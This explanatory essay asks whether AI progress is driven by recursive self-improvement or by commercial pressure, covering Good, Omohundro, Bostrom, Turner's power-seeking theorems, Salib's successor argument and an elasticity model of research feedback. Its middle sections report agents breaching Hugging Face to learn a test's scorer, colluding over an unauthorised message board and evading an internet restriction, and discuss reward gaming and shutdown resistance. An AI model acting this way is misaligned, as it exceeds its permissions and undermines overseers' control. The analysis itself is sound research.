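# Whether AI improvement feeds on itself or is driven by commercial pressure

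## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, economists and a few AI theorists. It has become a practical question because the companies that build the most capable AI systems, called "frontier models", now use those systems in their own research. Some observers conclude that AI development has entered, or will soon enter, a loop in which AI makes better AI ever faster, until people lose control of it. Others think AI development is "runaway" only in the sense that companies are competing for money and are afraid to stop.

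### Three readings of "runaway"

On one reading, AI improvement runs away because AI systems themselves pursue it. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2007 that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. Greater capability would be an instrumental goal, meaning one an agent pursues because it helps achieve its other goals. A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes would both do better if they were smarter. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Omohundro's passage in a survey of the term's history.

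The research-feedback reading needs no such motive. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whom Cunningham also quotes, wrote in 2025 of a "runaway feedback loop". AI that could do the work of any remote research worker at a leading AI company would quickly develop more advanced AI, which would then develop still more advanced AI. The AI may not want anything. Programmers similarly use each version of a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into instructions for a computer, to build the next version, although the compiler has no desire to improve.

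The commercial reading is that companies want revenue, investment and a lead over their rivals, and that "runaway" is a figure of speech, as in "runaway spending". This reading draws on a reasonable suspicion of the people who talk most about recursive self-improvement (RSI). *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School saw "some marketing" in the AI company Anthropic's account of its AI-driven productivity, but also a lot of sincere belief. The analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed investments had gone to start-ups focused on RSI. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the numbers, but it isn't evidence of whether they will turn out to be right.

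The commercial and research-feedback readings can both be true, because money can be part of the loop. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips that are used to make better models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat it as self-evident that such effects are under way inside individual firms. Proof that a laboratory is motivated by money therefore does not refute the claim that AI is speeding up its research. Whether any AI system wants to be smarter is a separate question, which proof of faster research would not settle.

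### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The research-feedback reading got its classic form from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument comes out as follows:

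1. People can build such an ultraintelligent machine.
2. The design of machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit that condition. His date was wrong, but that does not undermine his reasoning.

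The weak point is the move from line 3 to line 4. Line 3 yields only one round of better machines. An explosion needs many rounds, so the argument must also assume that the returns to further improvement don't fall too fast, which Good did not state. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next manages 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving but never get more than about 21% better than the first. If every generation manages 10% instead, ten generations multiply capability by about 2.6 and fifty generations by about 117. If each generation takes as long as the one before, even this is only steady growth, and an explosion would require the gains to get larger or the generations to come faster.

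The philosopher David Chalmers stated the hidden premise in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues single out Good's word "unquestionably" for the same reason, since the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some input that AI cannot supply limits the loop.

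In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the size of these returns as the open question. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, while warning that he was not arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down twenty-eight minutes later. It rose that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the pile had reached 1.0006 on its immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time people have to react therefore depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes, as well as on how strong the loop is.

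Yudkowsky then sketched a case for each regime in AI. Improvement fizzles if each equal step forward requires exponentially more computing power. It burns steadily if AI merely joins a world economy in which inventors have long used their discoveries to make further ones, producing roughly exponential growth. The case for an explosion is that an AI could use its gains to build itself a larger or faster brain, which humans could never do with the gains from farming, science and computers.

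*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the blog posts in which the two disagreed in 2008 about where such a loop would run. Yudkowsky pictured one system that redesigns itself. He wrote that the human brain had stayed the same throughout history while its products improved, whereas an AI that rewrote its own workings would be improving the improver. He expected its progress to be flat below some threshold and to go "FOOM" above it. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked why no small team with mutually improving tools had ever moved far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that tools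 need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its next input, and he attributed Engelbart's failure largely to this. Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes two opposing effects across a whole economy. Innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more of the remaining ones.

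### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers ("weights") and a procedure that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Making one has roughly five parts, and AI can help with each.

1. Algorithms. Researchers choose the layout of the network and the rule by which a computer will adjust its weights. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a given capability requires, and it doubles when the requirement halves. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5 times a year.
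2. Data. Staff collect text, computer code, images and other material, clean it, and decide on the mixture.
3. Experiments. Before the company commits itself to an expensive run, researchers try out their ideas in smaller ones and discard most of them. The computation for these trials is experimental compute, and it is larger than outsiders might guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs.
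4. The training run. Thousands of chips work through the data. With text, the network predicts the next fragment, a program compares the prediction with the real continuation, and the weights shift slightly to make the right answer likelier next time. The computation that goes into training the model is training compute.
5. Reinforcement learning. The network attempts tasks, for instance mathematics problems or programming jobs. An automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works most easily where scoring is cheap: a program passes its tests or it fails them.

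Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2026, describes day-to-day AI research as a grinding pursuit of small gains. Much of this work is software engineering, so automation seemed near to him. He thought that the models of the time had trouble running experiments reliably over several days and often could not come up with interesting hypotheses at all. But a gifted researcher with many automated juniors might not need the models to supply hypotheses.

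How much an army of automated researchers would help depends on Good's missing premise about how many improvements remain to be found. Ball reports a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of roughly fourfold efficiency gains a year from human-led research. Ball suggests that if many improvements remain undiscovered, ten times as many researchers might find them ten times as fast. If human researchers are already finding most of the practical improvements, automation might double the rate or raise it by a fifth. In his lowest case, there are no extra gains to find, and the laboratories reach the same ones sooner.

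AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes many specialised tools that each remove some friction from research, and rejects the idea of a single entity that modifies itself. One such tool is automatic differentiation, software that works out how each weight should change. Researchers once had to derive the formulas for this by hand for every family of models. This account is much closer to Hanson's 2008 picture than to Yudkowsky's. But Ball expects the automation to happen almost entirely in private at a few laboratories, which fits poorly with Hanson's large community of tool builders.

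### Growth, acceleration, feedback and elasticity

Progress accelerates, in the sense that matters here, when its percentage growth rate rises. This is often confused with fast progress, but AI could improve very quickly for years without accelerating. For example, $1,000 in an account that pays 5% a year, compounded annually, earns $50 in the first year, $52.50 in the second and about $78 in the tenth. The dollar amounts rise every year, but the growth is exponential without accelerating, because the rate stays at 5% and each doubling takes about fourteen years. If the rate climbed to 6% and then 7%, growth would accelerate and each doubling would take less time than the last.

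The savings account is also a feedback loop, a process whose output later becomes an input, because interest joins the balance and earns more interest. Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies arguably have such loops and that AI has had them for a long time, so finding one tells us little. The strength of the loop matters more. Economists measure it with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a café hires 1% more staff, keeps the same kitchen and tables, and serves 0.5% more customers, the elasticity of customers to staff is 0.5. For the savings account, the elasticity of interest to the balance is 1, so the balance's growth rate stays constant. If a loop has several links, its strength is the product of their elasticities. Whether acceleration can feed itself depends on whether the combined strength of all the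 loops exceeds 1.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps getting faster even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. The condition about outside inputs is needed because a laboratory that doubles its staff and chips every year may well speed up with no help from AI.

"Intelligence explosion" is a stronger term still. In ordinary use it means a very rapid rise in capability driven by AI improving AI, and in formal models it means growth without limit in finite time. For example, if one doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Few people take the infinity literally. In 2020 David Roodman found the same behaviour in an equation fitted to the history of world output, and wrote that it "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

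### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The term RSI blurs most of these distinctions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 research papers and found a vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") that lumps together very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the public debate in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they had co-written. Everyone, they wrote, uses RSI for some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. People disagree about how much feedback it takes:

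- Any feedback at all. The note places the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk here, among others.
- Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, which is how Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, uses the term.
- Full autonomy, where AI designs and develops its own successor. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for this.

Even one author can use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in more than one sense. According to Cunningham's survey, Clark distinguished in June 2026 between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor by itself, and a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity starts to compound. The METR researchers have abandoned RSI as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

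The same fact can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Ball wrote that staff at frontier laboratories now frequently say that AI writes most or all of their code. If they are right, RSI in the any-feedback sense is already here, because that code is used to make the next model. Whether growth is faster than exponential remains open. If coding took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI cut that to nothing, the other 60% would remain, and the researcher would work at most about 1.7 times as fast. Full autonomy also remains open, because people may still choose the questions, divide up the computing power and decide which results to believe, even if AI writes the code. In June 2026, Favaro and Clark, who work at one of these laboratories, wrote "We are not there yet" about RSI in their own sense.

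Someone who says "RSI has begun" and someone who says "RSI is nowhere in sight" may thus agree on every fact. To get past the word, a judge has to take a series of narrower questions, in an order that keeps an answer to one from passing as an answer to another:

1. Whose incentive is it? The drive towards more capable AI may come from the systems, from the companies that build them, or from both.
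2. Is progress getting faster, as opposed to merely being fast?
3. If it is, does AI cause the speed-up? Companies have also been adding money, staff and chips.
4. Is the loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating after those other inputs stop growing?
5. Can it last? A loop that is strong enough this year may weaken as easy improvements run out, or as chips, data or human judgement fall short.
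6. Can people stop it? A strong loop with slow steps may leave time to intervene, and a company that could intervene may still have commercial reasons to carry on.

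## Do AI systems themselves seek to become more capable?

On the literal reading of "runaway", AI systems try to become more capable because greater capability serves their goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that words like "want" and "fear" can be metaphors here. The argument depends on how a system acts, not on whether it has feelings, and a system that can plan towards an objective will act as if it wanted or feared things.

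### Why almost any goal might favour self-improvement

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He explained the drive to self-improve in a short conference talk, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*. The steps are:

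1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Some of the actions open to a powerful system are changes to its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes it learn faster or compute more efficiently helps with everything it does afterwards.
4. So it has a strong reason to make such changes, whatever its goal is.

The same argument applies to resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Omohundro said that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist being switched off (because it could no longer play chess), copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, since a capable system would treat each barrier as a problem to solve.

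Omohundro also saw self-modification as a danger to the system itself. If a change subtly alters its goals, the system will behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. He concluded that such systems would study themselves closely before changing anything, but he did not consider that they might decide not to modify themselves at all.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* turned this into two general theses. The first is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable system could have the sole final goal of calculating digits of pi. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and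 more resources. Even an agent with a modest final goal might pursue these. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. Bostrom kept the list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively suggested that catastrophe might be the default outcome of building a machine far smarter than people.

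In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that becoming more intelligent does not always help an agent reach its goals. Learning takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has permanently attached itself to a rock and has less use for it. Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. He also dislikes the word "drive", because an agent can have good reasons to do something without having a drive to do it, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

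### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; conference version 2021) proved a version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open.

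A small decision tree shows why staying on can be an agent's best choice even if it doesn't value survival. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which leads to an end state called Off, or stay on and then choose between two other end states, A and B. Only the end states carry rewards. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. Off gets the 3 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, so staying on is best in four cases out of six. If staying on led to nine end states instead of two, it would be best nine times out of ten. Staying on is usually best because it gives the agent access to more of the end states that could carry the highest reward.

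In the theorem, "most" means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more options as favour the other. The particular reward function that a designer picks may favour either choice. If the designer puts the 3 on Off, the optimal policy is to shut down.

Turner and colleagues also defined power as a number, roughly the average reward per step that an agent acting optimally can get from its next step onwards, across many reward functions. In one example, they drew each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. The values below come from their formulas, with a reward counting half as much for each step it is delayed.

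| Where the agent is | What it can do next | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay there for ever | 0.50 |
| A room with two spots, only one of which allows it to stay | Stay, or go back and forth | 0.61 |
| A room with two spots, both of which allow it to stay | Settle in whichever is better, or go back and forth | 0.67 |

The first number is the average of one random draw and the last is the average of the better of two.

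Greater power in this sense means a better choice of future states, not greater intelligence or more chips. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal because its training is finite. Turner and colleagues left extending the theorem to learned policies for future work. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that large-scale reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking policies under most reward settings. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this conjecture goes well beyond anything they proved and needs its own argument.

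Thorstad's best objection replaces the state Off with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland holds five end states in the small tree above, it has five of the seven places where the highest reward could be, and the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there and never leave. A defender of the theorem could reply that any sophisticated agent would see that the five states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it makes the answer depend on how the agent values the states, so the number of states no longer predicts much. The theorem still holds mathematically, but it is a poor guide to what a particular AI system will do.

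Thorstad also distinguishes finding something useful from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar concession about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the power-seeking claim again and found at least some truth in it, but thought it might have limited use for prediction because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

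### What random goals would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if something would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent is likely to pursue it. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. To find out which actions rational agents would tend to choose, he imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

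In a one-off decision between two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that leave it more choices later. The last bias agrees with Turner's result. For example, suppose someone offers the agent a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desires over the prizes are random and it loses nothing by waiting, it takes the first prize only if that is the one it wants most, so there is a 90% chance that it waits.

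Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources. If anything, he thinks the preference for predictability might count slightly against enhancement, since an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once its thinking has changed.

A natural objection is that enhancement is valuable because it prepares an agent for its later choices, whatever they turn out to be, and that Gallow's simple decisions leave this out. This is a fair objection to his one-off choices but a weaker one to his sequences, where later choices do count. But having more choices can conflict with having more predictability. When a reader raised such a case online, Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He said that his theory of rationality was standard, and that any objection should be to how he had spread probability over desires.

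That is also where the argument stops matching real models, because their goals aren't chosen at random. Gallow grants that training an AI for a task may well make it likelier to want to do that task, but he sets this concern aside. Turner's theorem, on the other side of the debate, has the same gap. Both results describe what holds across possible goals or rewards, but an actual model's behaviour depends on its training.

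### The successor problem

Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow's analysis gives the most support to the preservation of one's own desires. Salib explains how this could discourage an AI from improving itself. He argues that if people have reason to fear a smarter machine whose goals differ from theirs, then so does an AI that is considering building one.

His example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, which builds a more capable AI to help. If it gives the successor another goal, such as collecting steel, the successor may dismantle its maker for the steel. Giving the successor an exact copy of the goal isn't safe either. If each AI's goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the original has built a more capable competitor for the same resources.

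Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize that an improved version might not share its goals, and to ensure that it does. A system that can improve itself before it can recognize the risk will go ahead. One that recognizes the risk but can't yet solve it should stop. One that already has a solution can go ahead safely, at least by its own standards. Salib thinks the second case is the most likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to notice the problem, but people still find it hard to solve. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level "if AIs have their way".

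Several readers objected that an AI could upgrade itself instead of building a separate successor. Salib, writing on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replied that this carries the same risk, because an upgraded version with different goals would want to keep them. He conceded that an AI might be able to detect the change in goals just before it happened and stop improving, but he doubted it.

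Competition is a harder problem for Salib's argument. If ninety-nine AIs refuse to build successors, one that doesn't care what its successor wants may still produce the next generation. Salib replies that AIs may find it easier than people to agree on restraint, and he cites work in game theory. But this reply depends heavily on agreements among systems that may have very different goals. His argument also assumes an agent that cares what happens to its goals in the distant future. A model that only tries to finish its current task doesn't care about this, so it has neither Omohundro's reason to improve itself nor Salib's reason to refrain.

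Salib's argument makes it less obvious that a rational machine would choose to improve itself. It gives much less reason to expect AI progress to plateau, because companies currently decide whether to train the next model.

### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model that has to repair a program may get a high score when the repair works, but it gets no credit for being more capable later. A separate training program, not the model itself, changes the model's weights after the attempt. An attempt that spent half its time on making the model smarter would probably leave the repair unfinished and score badly. So ordinary training has no direct way to produce a drive to self-improve.

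Training could indirectly lead a model to seek more capability. In some tasks, a model may score higher if it obtains extra computing time or files it was not supposed to use. Unless the scoring penalises this behaviour, training will make it more likely, and it might carry over to other tasks. Similarly, a model trained on AI research could get high scores for improving other models. It would then be good at improving AI, but it might or might not do so without being asked.

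The most important possibility for Omohundro's argument is that a model might come to pursue a lasting goal of its own, because his argument about useful means would then start to apply. Thorstad warns against confusing the function that training rewards with whatever the model has learned to pursue internally, and notes that some researchers doubt it will learn to pursue any single function. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* thought that nobody has a good technical method for shaping an AI's motives precisely, so we may get desires we did not intend. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that they will include a desire for more capability.

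Models often learn to score well in ways their designers did not foresee. Salib describes a video-game experiment from 2008 in which the designers penalised AI players for getting killed. Some players found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they lost, which avoided the penalty without making them any better at the game.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most striking unsanctioned behaviour of 2026 looks more like this than like Omohundro's chess robot. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing a large number of these agents, which are models connected to software that lets them carry out long series of actions on a computer.

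METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its report in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

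The incident is strong evidence that agents will cross boundaries for the sake of a task, and that large numbers of them can do it together. It also gives some support to the general idea of instrumental goals, because access to someone else's computers was apparently a means of getting information about scoring. But seeking that information is roughly what one would expect from systems that people have trained to get high scores. Any judgement about the motives of hundreds of agents is uncertain, and METR worded its own cautiously, but what it found does not look like an attempt by the agents to make themselves or their successors more capable.

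Other cases from the same months are harder to interpret. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during a training run and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work on its most capable models. The OpenAI case comes closest to an AI system seeking to become more capable, since using another model's answers is a way of borrowing its ability. But it doesn't show that the agent wanted to become more capable, just as looking up an answer during an exam doesn't show that a student wants to be cleverer.

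None of these incidents is a convincing case of a model acquiring computing power to improve itself, or altering its own training, without being asked. A few disclosed incidents can't rule out that this has happened elsewhere, but they do show that agents can escape their limits without wanting to improve themselves.

### What would count as a real drive

Better evidence would have to rule out the simpler explanation that the model was trying to score well on its current task. These observations would go some way towards that:

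- The model seeks more computing power, or changes to its own training, across many unrelated tasks, and without any suggestion in its instructions that it should.
- It does so even where the extra capability cannot help with the current task, or where it has to accept a lower score to get it.
- It tries to make the gain last after the task is over, for example by influencing the data or the scoring that will shape its successor.
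- When people block one route, it looks for another, as Omohundro predicted.

A single test item would not be enough to show that a model seeks to become more capable, because the model might take extra computing power out of habit if this had helped in training. A test could instead offer the extra power in pairs of tasks that differ only in whether it is useful, and in whether the benefit would arrive before or after the task ends. If the model took the offer only when that raised its current score, pursuit of the score would be enough to explain its behavior. If it also accepted a loss in return for benefits that came much later, that would be some evidence that Omohundro's argument describes real systems.

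AI progress could be "runaway" in the sense that AI research speeds up further AI research, whether or not models want to become more capable. Models already do AI research when people assign it to them, and like a compiler, they can do the work without any interest in the result. The speed of this loop depends on how much useful work they do and how much the next model gains from it. If models did turn out to want more capability, that would matter a great deal for whether people could control them.

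## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In the 15 September 2026 version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues derive a test of whether the research loop can sustain its own acceleration. They add up the routes by which better algorithms lead to still better algorithms, and check whether the total, measured as an elasticity, exceeds 1. The test is based on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies.

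### The Jones model

In Jones's model, new ideas come from researchers and from the stock of ideas that already exist. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take the stock to be algorithmic efficiency, A. The amount that researchers add to A in a year is:

new improvements per year = θ × L^λ × A^s

L is research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponents are the elasticities of improvements with respect to labour (λ) and the existing stock (s).

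The labour elasticity λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one idea, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff yields about 1.4 times as many improvements a year.

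The self-feedback elasticity s combines two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easy ideas. If the two effects cancel out, s is 0 and a fixed staff raises efficiency by the same amount every year. If efficiency starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year, its growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. Steady percentage growth from a fixed staff requires s to be exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that s is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries have needed more and more research effort to keep growing.

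In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) combine the two elasticities into a single number, the returns to research, which equals λ divided by (1 − s). This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort once growth is steady. If both elasticities are 0.5, the returns are 1, so a laboratory that triples its research effort every year will eventually triple its algorithmic efficiency every year too. The law is hard to fit to data. Erdil and colleagues warn that often no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than assuming input makes no difference.

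### Adding AI as a researcher

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI capability contribute to research alongside human labour. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, which they hold fixed for now. A gain in efficiency therefore leads to further gains in two ways. The first is the self-feedback that Jones already included. The second is that better algorithms make a more capable model, which helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this second effect is the product of the elasticities of its two steps.

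Some invented numbers show how the total comes about:

- A 1% gain in efficiency makes models 2% more capable.
- A 1% gain in capability yields 0.4% more improvements a year.
- The loop through AI therefore has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.
- Self-feedback adds another 0.4, for a total elasticity of 1.2.

The threshold is 1 because of how growth rates work. The growth rate of efficiency is the year's improvements divided by the existing stock. When the stock rises by 1%, the bottom of that fraction rises by 1%. If the total elasticity is 1.2, the top rises by 1.2%, so the growth rate goes up by about 0.2%. If the total is 0.8, the growth rate goes down by about 0.2%. With human labour and compute fixed, efficiency therefore accelerates when:

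self-feedback + (response of improvements to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the product. Another scale might turn the 2% in the example into 4%, but it would also turn the 0.4% into 0.2%, and the product would still be 0.8. The scale does matter for the claim that capability itself is accelerating. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI governance initiative, gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't have this problem because it is measured in compute. But efficiency could accelerate while capability does not, for instance if models reached a ceiling that better algorithms couldn't raise.

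A note for METR (2026) by two of the paper's authors calls the response of algorithmic progress to capability the most uncertain relationship in the model. So people who accept the condition can easily disagree about whether AI development meets it.

### Below, at and above 1

If the total elasticity stays constant at E, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and all outside inputs are fixed. The top row of the table has a self-feedback of 0.4, as in the example above, but no help from AI.

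| Total elasticity | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 times | 122 years | about 7,900 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

If the total is below 1, efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1, it accelerates. With a total of 1.2, infinitely many doublings take about 7.7 years altogether, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point.

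The table also shows that a feedback loop can have a large effect without being self-sustaining. A loop of strength 0.4 raises the total from 0.4 to 0.8, which is still below the threshold, but it cuts the wait for a thousandfold gain from 122 years to 20.

No real process would follow the bottom row for long, because the nineteenth doubling would have to take less than a month and the forty-fourth less than a day. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, imagined a faster version in 1985, which Ord retells. In it, AI researchers run on computer chips and work out how to make the chips faster. When they double the speed of the chips, they also double their own speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is a total elasticity of 2. In reality, chip-making has needed more and more labour and capital for each doubling, and there are physical limits to how fast a chip can get.

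Ord also objects more generally to infinities of this kind. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but in reality it comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite. Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough, which Ord thinks is very unlikely.

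Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord's example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would rise forever, but the measure would be finite on every date. He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would start at the pace human researchers can manage, accelerate as the rounds of improvement get shorter, settle into fast but steady exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally plateau.

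The infinity is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the condition. A process that followed the bottom row of the table for only ten doublings would improve algorithms a thousandfold in under six years. But elasticities can change as AI improves, and Ord argues that an elasticity above 1 over some range is only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, just as one below 1 is limited evidence against it. Cunningham and colleagues agree that their condition may hold for a while and then fail, producing what they call a "growth spurt".

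### A speed-up is not enough

Suppose that research effort triples every year and algorithmic efficiency triples with it, so that the returns to research are 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the same round numbers in their own rough calibration. The simplest way to get returns of 1 is to let improvements rise one-for-one with effort and to set self-feedback to 0. Now a new AI tool doubles the number of improvements that a given research effort yields, but the tool itself never gets any better. Their equation for the growth rate gives the following results:

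| Years since the tool arrived | Efficiency without the tool | Efficiency with the tool | Rate of progress, compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.06 times |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 1.02 times |

The speed-up is large in the first year, when efficiency rises fivefold instead of threefold, but it fades quickly. Researchers keep finding twice as many improvements as they would have without the tool, but they are soon adding them to a stock that is almost twice as large, so the percentage gain falls nearly back to what it was. The tool leaves them with a permanent lead of about seven and a half months.

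The speed-up lasts longer if past discoveries help more, though it still fades. With self-feedback of 0.5 and a labour elasticity of 0.5, the returns to research are still 1, but progress takes two years, rather than one, to slow to 1.2 times its old rate. So even if AI has doubled the pace of research at a laboratory, progress could be almost back to its old rate two or three years later. The speed-up continues only if the help from AI keeps growing as models improve.

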